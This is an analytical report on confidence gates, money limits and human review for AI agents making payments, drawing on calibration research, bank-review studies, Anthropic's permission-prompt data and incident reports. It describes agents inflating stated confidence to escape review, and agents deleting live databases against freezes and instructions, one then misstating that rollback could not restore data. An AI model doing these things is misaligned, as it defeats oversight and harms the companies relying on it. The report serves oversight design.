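An agent can earn more reward by overstating its confidence if its training rewards finishing tasks without help and a clerk checks its work only when its stated confidence is low. Inflated ratings helped loan officers get their loans approved in much the same way. Models can be overconfident without this incentive, so the question is whether basing review on stated confidence makes them more overconfident.

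### Scoring confidence for accuracy

A developer can train an agent to state accurate confidence by scoring its stated probability against the outcome. Such a scoring rule is strictly proper if only stating the true probability brings the best average score. The Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, is strictly proper.

Suppose the agent is right on 85% of a certain kind of invoice. If it states 0.85, its penalty is 0.0225 when it is right and 0.7225 when it is wrong, which averages 0.1275. If it states 0.90 or 0.80, the average is 0.1300. In general, if the true probability is p and the agent states r, the average penalty is

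p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The agent can't change the first part by what it states, and the second part is zero only if r equals p.

Some penalties that look sensible reward overstated confidence. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of the squared difference, it would average 0.255 for stating 0.85 and only 0.15 for stating 1.00, so the agent would do best by always claiming to be certain.

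### Adding a reward for acting alone

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study what happens when the agent gets a second reward each time it passes a confidence gate. Let g be the gate, w the weight on the Brier score, and A the reward for approval. An agent whose true probability p is below the gate can state exactly g and pass. This earns more than honesty when

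A > w × (g − p)²

The table shows which stated confidence earns the agent the most when the gate is 0.90, the weight is 1 and the approval reward is 0.01. This reward is small compared with the full point the agent loses for stating complete confidence in a wrong payment.

| True probability | Cost of stating 0.90 | Gain from approval | Report that earns the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | None needed | 0.01 either way | 0.92 |
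| 0.88 | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 0.85 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 0.81 | 0.0081 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.0100 | 0.01 | 0.80 or 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.0225 | 0.01 | 0.75 |

An agent gains by overstating its confidence whenever its true probability of being correct is between 0.80 and 0.90, so the company's gate is in effect at 0.80. If a review costs $5, a 0.90 gate is right for a $50 invoice, but a $50 invoice with a true probability of 0.81 now passes without review, at an expected loss of $9.50.

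The expected-loss rule does worse on large sums. If an agent is 90% sure of a $5,000 invoice but states the required 99.9%, it loses only 0.0098 points, which is less than the reward for approval, while the company takes on an expected loss of $500. The penalty is small because the Brier score squares the gap between 90% and 99.9%, even though 99.9% implies a hundredth of the errors.

An agent still has an incentive to overstate its confidence if the chance of approval rises gradually with stated confidence. Suppose the software approves payments at random, with a probability equal to the stated confidence. The agent then does best by adding 0.005 to every figure, except those already close to 1. The company could subtract the 0.005, but half of the payments with a stated confidence of about 0.50 would still go out unchecked. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) prove in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*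 that no rule whose approval probability rises in a straight line with stated confidence can approve all the payments it should and stop the rest.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) addresses the same problem in experts who have a stake in the decision their forecast will influence. It proposes a compensation rule, a payment that, combined with the expert's own stake, makes honesty the best policy. In the example, the developer could deduct 0.01 points whenever the gate approves a payment. Setting the deduction requires knowing the size of the reward for approval, and a company that rents the model usually doesn't know it.

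### The trilemma

Lovén and colleagues also prove that an agent can't maximize helpfulness, calibration and autonomy at the same time. Helpfulness means always choosing the action with the highest task reward, calibration means stating the true probability for each action, and autonomy means never needing approval.

When an agent's confidence is below a sharp cut-off, it can do any two of these three things, but not all of them: take the action it prefers, report its confidence honestly, and avoid review. Suppose the agent is 85% sure that it should pay a builder's $3,000 invoice, and a clerk must approve any payment if the agent's stated confidence is below 90%. It can propose the full payment, state 85% and wait for the clerk. It can state 90% and pay in full at once. Or it can pay only the $1,000 that it is 95% sure about, which is honest and needs no approval but leaves $2,000 of the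 invoice unpaid.

The impossibility follows almost by definition, because an honest agent that is 85% sure can't pass a gate that requires 90% confidence. The result about rewards is more useful to a company because it predicts when an agent will overstate its confidence to gain autonomy.

Lovén and colleagues define calibration more strictly than usual, requiring an agent's stated confidence to be right for each action. An agent can meet the usual definition by stating its average success rate for every invoice. It could therefore do well on an ordinary calibration test and still avoid review by reporting that average for invoices it is less sure about.

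Overstatement is also slow to detect. By the paper's bound, about 2,400 payments are enough to detect an overstatement of 0.05 with a 5% chance of error in either direction, and about 60,000 are enough to detect one of 0.01. The bound covers the worst case, so fewer would often be enough, but halving the overstatement roughly quadruples the number needed.

The impossibility proof assumes that some tasks fall below the gate even when the agent chooses the best action, and that the scoring rule is strictly proper. The prediction that agents will overstate their confidence also requires that approval bring a large enough reward to outweigh the loss of accuracy, and that training find the report that earns the most reward. The researchers argue that training strengthens whichever reports earned more reward, not that a language model works out its true chance of success and then decides to lie.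 With a sharp gate, training can still fail to produce overstatement, because moving from 0.85 to 0.86 slightly lowers the accuracy score without winning approval. Training that makes only small adjustments could therefore leave an honest agent honest, but training that tries a wider range of reports would find that 0.90 earns more reward.

This applies to agents trained or selected on a reward of this kind, and doesn't show that every deployed model overstates its confidence to avoid review. According to the paper, the usual methods of training models on human preferences don't score confidence for accuracy, and the models' overconfidence probably comes from raters who like confident answers. Hathidara's training, which improved calibration, scored accuracy but had no gate.

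Selection is easier to overlook than training. A company might try ten versions of its agent's instructions and keep the one that sends the fewest invoices to the clerk. Unless the company also checks each version's errors, it may have picked the one that overstates its confidence the most.

### An experiment with selected answers

Lovén and colleagues tested the theory by selecting among a model's answers. They had Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, generate 16,000 answers to 100 tasks in arithmetic, factual knowledge and programming. For each task, software chose the best of up to 32 answers using a score like the one above, with a Brier penalty plus a bonus if the answer's confidence reached the gate. They tested all 540 combinations of six numbers of candidate answers, six bonus sizes, three gates (0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) and five random seeds.

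The confidence figure was the average probability the model gave to its own words. The researchers had first asked the model to state its confidence, but it gave 1.0 for 93% of the selected answers and 0.95 for the rest, whether they were right or wrong.

With no bonus, choosing the best of 32 answers cut the Brier penalty by 50% compared with taking a single answer. With the largest bonus, the penalty for the chosen answers was 41% higher than with no bonus. On tasks where the model's accuracy was below the 0.7 gate, 65.8% of the chosen answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8 with a bonus, compared with 18.6% without selection. Choosing answers at random gave 19.2%, so the selection caused the concentration of answers just above the gate.

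The researchers repeated the whole experiment on two other open models, Gemma 2 and Yi, each with 9 billion parameters. All five hypotheses held on both. The table gives two of the effect sizes as Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two means in standard deviations (0.8 is conventionally large).

| Measure | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B | Yi 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks out of 100 with accuracy below the 0.7 gate | 72 | 61 | 88 |
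| Worse calibration with the largest bonus (d) | 1.10 | 0.76 | 1.06 |
| More overstatement on tasks below the gate than above it (d) | 5.35 | 6.37 | 3.84 |

The researchers themselves warn that the 5.35 is inflated. It compares individual answers instead of whole tasks, and overstatement on tasks above the gate is near zero by construction. There is a more serious reason to set it aside. When software chose the answers at random, the same comparison gave an even larger effect of 6.47. The model was simply overconfident on hard tasks, with or without a reward for passing the gate. The 1.10 is better evidence, because that effect disappeared under random choice. (The researchers had revised the test behind it, and one other, after fixing their original plan. They disclose this and archived both versions.)

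The experiment shows that the predicted distortion appears in real model outputs, but its design made that likely. The selection formula gave a bonus to answers with confidence above the gate, and the chosen answers then had confidence above it. Even the smallest bonus, 0.25, was 25 times the reward in the worked example, and a bonus above 1 outweighs any possible difference in accuracy. No model learned anything during the experiment. It is still unknown whether training would produce the same behaviour or whether much larger models would show it.

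### Raising the gate

A company that expects overstatement can set the gate higher. If it wants to approve payments with a true probability of at least t, Lovén and colleagues show that the right gate under the Brier score is

t + √(A/w)

With A at 0.01 and w at 1, this adds 0.10, so to approve payments that are at least 80% likely to be right, the company sets the gate at 0.90. The agent still overstates, but only on payments that the company wants to approve anyway. Lovén and Tarkoma conclude that inflated figures do no harm if the company uses them only to decide on approval. The inflation matters if someone else relies on the figures, such as an accountant estimating losses from bad payments.

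The method can fail at high probabilities, where a company needs it most. Ensuring a true probability of at least 0.90 already requires a gate of 1.00, and ensuring 0.99 would require a gate of 1.09, which is impossible. The method can work at 0.99 only if the reward for approval is at most 0.0001 times the weight on accuracy, and at 0.999 only if it is at most 0.000001 times that weight. If the company can't make the reward that small, it could approve a random share of payments instead. But with the original reward of 0.01, it could approve only 1% of the payments for which the agent states a confidence of 1.00 without giving the agent a reason to overstate its confidence in weaker ones.

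Switching to the logarithmic scoring rule would help, because its penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 1. With the same weights, a gate of about 0.998 would be enough for a true probability of 0.99. But the company would still need to know how much the agent's training rewarded approval compared with accuracy, and Lovén and Tarkoma list this among the features of their model that don't carry over easily to real systems.

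### Commitment and separate roles

Lovén and colleagues propose two solutions, each of which gives up some autonomy to keep helpfulness and calibration. In the first, called commitment, the company decides in advance which actions the agent may take in which situations, sends everything else to a competent person, and blocks any departure from the plan.

The proof assumes that the company can also enforce honest reporting, which is in doubt. Payment software can check whether a supplier is on a list or a delivery arrived, but it can't check whether the agent's real confidence is 0.93. The company can therefore enforce only the plan's rules about observable facts, such as a money limit.

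The second remedy is to have one system choose the payment and another, a critic, estimate the chance that it is right. The critic's training rewards only accuracy, so it gains nothing when a payment is approved. It needs as much information about the payment as the first system has. Small errors in its estimates will put some payments near the gate on the wrong side, even if its average calibration looks good.

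A critic with no incentive to overstate its confidence can still be poorly informed. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent reviewed other agents' data analyses and predicted how often a repeat of the analysis would reach a more positive conclusion. Its predictions correlated with the actual results at only 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when they didn't. Most of its predictions fell between 30% and 70%, which suggests it was hedging.

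A single model can also have separate rewards for its work and its reports. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that follows its main answer with a confession, a second output stating whether it followed its instructions. Training rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affected the reward for the main answer. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. When the researchers deliberately used a weak grader that the model could fool, the main answers got worse while the confessions became more accurate.

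This is encouraging evidence that separate rewards can keep a model's reports honest. But a confession covers broken instructions and doesn't give a probability of error, and in most of the missed cases the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake. An invoice agent that misread a total without noticing wouldn't confess it. The rewards would also stop being separate if a company sent every confessed doubt to the clerk and then trained the model to finish more payments alone, because confessing would then reduce the model's reward.

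*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the roles further by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model does its main work. Training the reporter therefore can't change how the model does that work. But the reporter also uses the model's other weights, so later training that rewards the model for acting alone could affect the reports too.

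### A calibrator that reads the agent's work

In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) built an estimator that is separate from the agent and much simpler. It takes 48 measurements of the probabilities the agent assigned to its own words during a task, such as how they changed from step to step and how steady they were at the end. A logistic regression, fitted to past tasks with known results, turns these measurements into one probability of success. The table compares the agent's stated confidence with the version of the estimator that uses only the most useful measurements.

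| Questions | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, calibrator | Ranking score, stated | Ranking score, calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The calibrator did better on every measure, but it improved ranking only slightly on Humanity's Last Exam. Most of its gain on that test probably came from learning that the agent usually fails.

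The method worked less well on unfamiliar kinds of task. A calibrator fitted to SimpleQA did well on another set of factual questions, but on GPQA its calibration error was 0.304, three times that of one fitted to GPQA itself. A general version, fitted to seven sets of questions, did better on GAIA, a test of planning and tool use that it had not seen. Its calibration error was 0.118, lower than the 0.142 of a calibrator fitted to GAIA, although its ranking was worse (0.647 against 0.686). A company would probably want to fit its own calibrator to past invoices, and would need a model whose provider releases word probabilities.

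The calibrator isn't rewarded for approving payments, but the agent's incentives can still affect its verdicts. It uses the same kind of signal that Lovén and colleagues used in their experiment, where selecting answers for approval raised the figure. If a developer trained the agent to pass the calibrator's check, the agent could learn to write in a way that looks confident. The calibrator is safest when nobody uses its verdicts to train or choose the agent.

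### Whether a money limit escapes the problem

A money limit removes an agent's reason to overstate confidence. Under a $500 limit, a $400 payment goes through whether the agent states 0.60 or 0.99, so the stated confidence affects only the agent's reward for accuracy. Lovén and Tarkoma note that agents report honestly again when approval doesn't depend on the report, but that a company then can't use the report to screen anything. A money limit instead screens payments by their amount, which the payment system reads directly.

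An agent that sets refunds or negotiates prices has some choice over the amount. If a customer is owed a $540 refund, an agent that gains from acting alone might offer $500 to avoid review. As before, it would weigh that gain against a penalty, here for a wrong refund instead of inaccurate confidence. Lovén and colleagues leave this case open because their analysis of the best gate lets the agent change what it reports but not what it does. Researchers have sometimes found AI agents working around restrictions in tests, so a company shouldn't assume that a money limit won't affect the amounts its agent proposes.

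A distorted amount is easier to detect than overstated confidence because it leaves evidence outside the agent. The customer can see that $40 is missing, and the company can look for amounts clustered just below $500. An overstated confidence figure looks the same as an accurate one until enough payments have gone wrong.

If a company applies the expected-loss rule only below a money limit, agents again have an incentive to overstate their confidence, but the limit reduces the damage. With the rewards in the worked example, an agent that is 90% sure of an $800 invoice would state 99.4% and avoid the clerk's review, at an expected loss of $80. If the limit were $1,000, a $5,000 invoice would go to the clerk whatever confidence the agent stated.

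## Whether review above the limit reduces losses

Every permission rule sends some cases to a person and assumes that the person will catch errors. The evidence on whether reviewers do so comes mainly from banks, where it is mixed, and from human approval of coding agents' actions, where it is mostly discouraging.

### A bank that added a second approval

The best evidence in favour of review comes from a large European bank. *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) analysed about 75,000 mortgage applications and found that requiring a risk manager's approval cut default rates by more than half. According to the working paper behind the article (Berg, 2014), a loan officer entered the applicant's details, and software calculated a rating and the size of the loan as a percentage of the home's value. Officers could approve the safer applications alone, while a risk manager accepted or rejected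 the riskier ones. The size of the loan in euros didn't affect whether an application needed review, so the study tests review, not money limits.

Until April 2009, only loans for more than the home's value needed a risk manager's approval. In May 2009, the bank extended the requirement to some smaller loans for borrowers with poor ratings. The table shows how many borrowers with loans of 90% to 100% of the home's value defaulted within two years.

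| Rating | Defaults before May 2009 | Defaults from May 2009 | Approval needed from May 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 5.3% | 3.4% | No |
| 5 | 9.4% | 4.4% | No |
| 6 | 14.2% | 2.5% | Yes |
| 7 | 17.4% | 3.5% | Yes |
| 8 | 16.0% | 4.8% | Yes |

Defaults fell in every row, partly because the economy was improving. At rating 5, where the approval rule stayed the same, they fell by about 53%. The same proportional fall at rating 6 would have brought the rate down to about 6.6%, but the rate dropped to 2.5%, about 60% lower. This comparison, called difference-in-differences, uses the loans that the new rule didn't affect to estimate what would have happened to the others without it. Berg's full version, which covers all the loans and adjusts for differences among borrowers, also gives a reduction of about 60% in the odds of default.

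Berg's other method, a regression discontinuity design, compares loans just on either side of the cut-off. Borrowers rated 6, whom the bank considered riskier than those rated 5, defaulted more often than them before the change in May 2009 and less often afterwards. Borrowers near the cut-off were similar in other ways, so review is the most likely explanation. Berg estimates that review lowered the default rate at the cut-off by about three percentage points.

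The first method's estimate could be wrong if something else happened to the riskier borrowers in May 2009, and the second's could be wrong if officers altered doubtful applications to get them past the cut-off, as officers did with consumer loans at a European bank. To check for such changes, Berg classified loans by each officer's first entries, which the mortgage bank had kept. The estimated effect fell only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points, although it became less certain.

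The bank loses less than the whole loan when a borrower defaults, because it can sell the home. After allowing for that, Berg estimates that review reduced expected losses by about 1% of the loan amount. That is roughly €1,400 on the average reviewed application of €139,000, probably far more than the cost of the risk manager's time. The figure leaves out the interest the bank would have earned on good loans that risk managers rejected.

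### Different incentives or better knowledge

The risk managers probably knew less about the borrowers than the loan officers did. They all worked in one city, never spoke to applicants, and relied on electronic copies of the documents. But the loan officers' pay depended on how much they lent, while the risk managers earned a fixed salary and got the blame if too many loans defaulted. Berg argues that review worked because of this difference in incentives.

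His examples make this plausible. One couple's application to buy an old house left out the cost of the refurbishment it clearly needed. Another application listed the same rental income twice. The risk manager rejected both, for problems that an officer paid by volume had little reason to look for. Risk managers also accepted some loans that looked weak on paper. They approved a €500,000 mortgage for a couple with no savings and temporary jobs because the couple's CVs showed that they would probably keep earning well.

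Review had about the same effect whether the loan officer was experienced or not, and Berg takes this as evidence that the risk managers' experience doesn't explain the result. The evidence is indirect because he didn't measure the risk managers' skill, and someone who reads doubtful applications all day may become good at noticing income that appears twice.

Risk managers accepted about 80% of the applications they reviewed. Berg doesn't report how many they altered or sent back for changes. Suppose 100 applications would lead to five defaults without review. If a risk manager rejects 20 and halves the default rate among the other 80, only two of the accepted loans default, so the other three must have been among the 20 rejected, which would be impressive selection. Some of the benefit may come earlier, if officers don't submit weak applications that they expect a risk manager to question.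 In slides from May 2014, Berg compares risk managers to the devil's advocate, who argued against proposed saints in the Catholic Church. He suggests that the advocate's presence was enough to discourage bad proposals, so the Church rarely rejected a candidate.

A company can't count on the same deterrent effect with an invoice agent, which may work no more carefully when it knows a clerk will check the payment. The clerk would then have to find the errors, and needs a reason to look for them. If the company judges the clerk by speed, the clerk has an incentive to approve payments quickly, much like a loan officer paid by volume.

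### What a reviewer can't see

Review looks less useful in the Swiss study of loan officers' ratings. At two of the banks, Brown and colleagues could match 3,889 ratings with records of whether the client later defaulted, and 161 did. The loan officers' judgement helped predict which clients would default. Among financially weak clients whose ratings didn't need approval, those whose rating an officer had raised by one notch were about four percentage points less likely to default, compared with an average default rate of 12.5%. The loan officers' judgement predicted default about as well when a credit officer had to approve the rating, even though the loan officers inflated those ratings more.

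The credit officers' corrections had no detectable relationship with default. They mostly lowered ratings that loan officers had raised, and clients with raised ratings were less likely to default. However, the study covered only 161 defaults, and it measured whether corrections made ratings more accurate, not whether credit officers prevented bad loans.

*Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use* (Liberti and Mian, 2008) shows how senior approvers treat their subordinates' opinions. The study covers 424 companies that borrowed from a multinational bank in Argentina in 1998. For each company, a loan officer collected audited figures and scored qualities such as the professionalism of its managers from 1 to 7. The bank's rules determined which of five levels would approve the loan before the officer gave any scores, so the officer couldn't use the scores to choose the approver.

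At the top three levels, the amount of credit depended more on the audited figures and less on the loan officer's scores than at the bottom two, even among companies assessed by the same officer. Distance seems to explain the difference more than rank does. Second-level approvers always worked in the same branch as the loan officer, and they gave the scores about as much weight as the officers did. At the third level, 17 loans had an approver in the officer's branch and 37 had one elsewhere, and the scores counted for much less when the approver was elsewhere. The scores lost less weight when the officer had long experience at the bank.

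Relying less on opinions doesn't necessarily make decisions worse. Liberti and Mian found no systematic difference in later defaults or profits between companies approved at high and low levels. But Argentina's economic crisis began soon afterwards, so those outcomes are a poor test of the decisions.

These results can all be true because the reviewers faced different problems. The mortgage decisions depended largely on documents that a risk manager could read as well as a loan officer could, and the loan officer had a reason to overlook problems in them. The Swiss credit officers were correcting loan officers' opinions of small businesses, and the loan officers probably knew those businesses better. The credit officers had good reason to suspect exaggeration but little information to tell which opinions were exaggerated. The distant approvers in Argentina gave more weight to figures that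 an auditor had checked.

Many invoice errors are closer to the mortgage case. A duplicate payment, a wrong total or a changed bank account shows up in records the clerk can open. But if the approval request contains only the agent's summary and a confidence of 0.97, the clerk has little to review except the agent's opinion. A useful request would include the invoice, the purchase order and earlier payments to the supplier.

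### How often people catch an agent's errors

The most detailed published figures on people who approve an agent's actions come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts, compared with 93% in an earlier report. They reject 39% of its plans, though some may do so simply because they prefer a different approach.

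Anthropic interprets the 97% as a sign that many users click "approve" by reflex, but most of the actions may have been harmless. Measuring how many errors people catch requires planting some, so Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, telling them only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which didn't run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

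This is a direct measurement, but Anthropic commissioned it while preparing to replace most permission prompts with its own AI classifier. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. A clerk who has to answer for the company's money would probably do better, but even one who caught four times as many errors would miss nearly half of them. No other published study seems to measure how often people catch an agent's dangerous actions.

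The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed. Using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. Claude Code now asks the user to take over approvals only if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems. Neither detection rate applies directly to payments, since a forged invoice can look much more ordinary than a command that deletes a database.

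Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence because users generally chose their mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. Some of them may have good reason to trust it. But a clerk who can click "always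 approve this supplier" can change the company's permission rule while trying to clear a queue.

### Tired reviewers and the easier answer

Bank staff can also become less careful as the day goes on. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021) covers 26,501 decisions by 30 credit officers at a large bank in March 2016. Each officer handled an average of 46 requests a day from businesses to change their loan terms. The officers approved about 40%, and the researchers treat rejection as the easier choice.

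A typical request had a 36.3% chance of approval before 11 a.m. The chance was about four percentage points lower between 1 and 2 p.m., recovered in the middle of the afternoon, and dropped again after 5 p.m. The researchers adjusted for loan size, the borrower's rating and the officer. The bank didn't record when officers took breaks, so the pattern is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it. Differences between individual officers were much larger than the effect of the time of day.

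Baer and Schnall estimate that the bank would have collected another $509,023 that month if officers had approved requests at their early-morning rate all day. In their model, about 32 more loans would have been repaid, which averages roughly $16,000 each, but the median loan balance was $3,570. A few large loans therefore probably account for much of the total, which makes the estimate fragile.

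The tired credit officers rejected more requests, while Anthropic's testers approved more dangerous commands as their sessions went on. People may fall back on the easier answer when they stop paying attention, which would explain both results. For an invoice clerk, the easier answer is probably "approve", because a rejection means writing to the supplier. A company could change that by requiring the clerk to enter the purchase order number before approving, though none of these studies tested this.

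Sending the clerk more invoices can therefore make review less effective. In the earlier example of 1,000 invoices a month, a $500 limit sends the clerk 300 invoices, 10 of them wrong, and a $2,000 limit sends 80, four of them wrong. Suppose the clerk catches 80% of errors among 80 invoices but only 30% among 300. The clerk then catches an average of 3.2 errors a month under the $2,000 limit, at a review cost of $400, and three under the $500 limit, at a cost of $1,500. The clerk reviews the four wrong invoices above $2,000 under either limit, but catches an average of only 1.2 of them under the $500 limit.

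### How a fallible clerk changes the rule

If the clerk catches only 60% of errors, the expected-loss rule calls for a $5 review when

0.6 × (1 − p) × L > 5

where p is the probability that the payment is right and L is the stake. For a $500 invoice, the confidence needed to skip the review falls from 99% to about 98.3%. The table extends the calculation to other detection rates, including the two lowest from Anthropic's experiment. The last two columns assume that the agent gets 1% of invoices wrong.

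| Errors the clerk catches | Confidence needed to pay $500 without review | Smallest invoice worth a $5 review | Average loss left after reviewing a $10,000 invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.0% | $500 | $0 |
| 80% | 98.8% | $625 | $20 |
| 60% | 98.3% | $833 | $40 |
| 13.6% | 92.6% | $3,676 | $86 |
| 5% | 80.0% | $10,000 | $95 |

Under this rule, the agent gets more freedom as the clerk gets worse at reviewing, even though the agent is no safer. Skipping a $5 review that catches almost nothing is correct, but the company still bears most of the loss on its large invoices, whether or not the clerk reviews them.

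The company should consider paying for a better review of large invoices. Suppose a $15 check, which includes phoning the supplier on a known number, catches 95% of errors. On a $10,000 invoice with a 1% chance of being wrong, the $5 check costs an average of $45, including losses from the errors it misses, and the $15 check costs $20. On a $500 invoice with the same chance of being wrong, the checks cost $7 and $15.25, so paying the invoice without either check is cheaper, at an average loss of $5.

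The clerk also needs a limit. The formula for the most an agent can lose covers only payments it makes alone, so if the clerk approves everything, losses on larger invoices have no cap. Banks give each level of management its own approval limit. A company could do the same by having its payment software require a second approver above $20,000, and by capping the total one clerk can approve in a week.

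The company can find out which row of the table applies by planting false invoices in the clerk's queue and having the software block them even if the clerk approves them. If the clerk catches 30 out of 50, the clerk's true catch rate is probably between about 46% and 74%. The false invoices should include the kinds of error the agent makes, because a clerk who notices every wrong total may still miss a changed bank account.

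## Whether money measures what is at stake

A money limit and the expected-loss rule both need an estimate of how much an action could cost. For an invoice, the obvious estimate is the amount on it, which can be far too high because the company can often recover a mistaken payment. An action can also cause a loss far larger than the amount spent. For example, an agent can delete a database with a command that costs nothing to run, and a rule based only on payments will never send that command to the clerk.

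### From the amount to the loss

Suppose the company recovers a share r of a mistaken payment of A, and the mistake goes on to cause further damage that averages D. The average loss is then

A × (1 − r) + D

For example, a company's agent pays a $10,000 deposit for a conference venue but books the wrong date. The venue refunds 95% of the deposit, and correcting the booking takes $50 of staff time, so the company loses $550. The same week, the agent sends the $200 renewal of the company's fire insurance to the wrong account. The company gets half of the money back, but the policy lapses. If there is a 1% chance of a $50,000 fire before anyone notices the lapse, the expected fire damage is $500 and the expected total loss is $600.

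The table also includes a deleted customer database, which would cost this invented company $100,000. It shows how confident the agent must be before the expected-loss rule lets it skip a $5 review.

| Mistake | Amount | Average loss | Confidence needed, using the amount | Confidence needed, using the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date for the venue | $10,000 | $550 | 99.95% | 99.1% |
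| Insurance renewal sent to the wrong account | $200 | $600 | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| Customer database deleted | $0 | $100,000 | None | 99.995% |

The $200 insurance payment needs slightly more care than the $10,000 deposit. A $500 limit holds the deposit and lets the insurance payment through, even though the company could lose up to about $50,000 on the insurance.

The recovery rate should come from the company's own records, because refund terms don't show whether anyone will notice the mistake in time. If the company spots only 80% of wrong bookings before the refund deadline, it recovers 76% on average instead of 95%. The average loss rises to $2,450 and the required confidence to 99.8%. The rate also shouldn't come from the invoice or the agent, since a fraudster can promise a full refund.

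### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not bring the data back, but he recovered it anyway. The Stack noted that Replit's documentation said a rollback also reverses database changes.

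No limit on payments would have stopped the database deletion, because the agent didn't pay for anything. A confidence gate would have stopped it only if the agent had reported doubt, and there is no published figure for the agent's confidence. The expected-loss rule needs a dollar value for the database, and even with one, the rule would have allowed the deletion if the agent had stated complete confidence. A money limit would have blocked the deletion, whatever the agent reported, if the software had assigned it a value above the limit, say $50,000.

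Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company's changes included automatic separation of development databases from live ones, better rollbacks and a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation is the most relevant change here because an agent that can't reach the live data can't delete it, whatever the data is worth.

PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, fared worse in April 2026. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor caused a 30-hour outage. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login credential didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider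 Railway, despite instructions not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked.

The founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Railway let a single call erase a volume without confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and an access token with broad permissions let the agent reach beyond the test environment. PocketOS had no easy way to recover the data, so it started rebuilding what it could by hand.

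Both agents deleted a live database, but Lemkin could restore his because an earlier version of it had survived. So whether a deletion can be reversed depends on the system as well as the command. A company should test that it can restore its data before it treats deletion as low-risk.

### A wrong answer about a refund

An AI system can also create a debt just by answering a question. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the page it linked to contradicted this. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and the airline later refused a partial refund.

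In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website.

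A $500 limit on payments would not have applied, because the chatbot made no payment. A $500 limit on promises would have sent the answer to a person, but a $1,000 limit would not. A limit on promises is also harder to enforce than one on payments, because software has to recognise that a sentence is a promise and estimate its possible cost. A confidence gate might have helped, but Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so it is unclear whether the chatbot could have reported doubt. The simplest safeguard would have been to answer refund questions with the text of the official policy.

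The sum was small, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. If 500 customers had relied on it, the airline could have owed about C$325,000, even though each answer put only a small amount at risk. As with payments, an agent needs a cumulative limit as well as a limit on each action.

### Access that costs nothing

In the PocketOS case, the agent did more damage with the token than it was likely to do with any purchase. Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that companies need separate checks on the access an agent gains and the money it spends.

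In the paper's main example, a company allows an agent to spend $20 on one isolated cloud computer that can only read data. The price, order and delivery receipt are all correct, but the computer arrives with an administrator's credential and can act on outside networks. The payment record would be the same if the computer had come with the limited access the company wanted.

Zhu and Wang prove that no rule based only on the payment record can handle both cases correctly. Because the records are identical, the rule must give the same answer for both computers, and that answer is wrong for one of them. To get both right, the software must check what the seller actually delivered or have a reliable guarantee of the most the computer could do.

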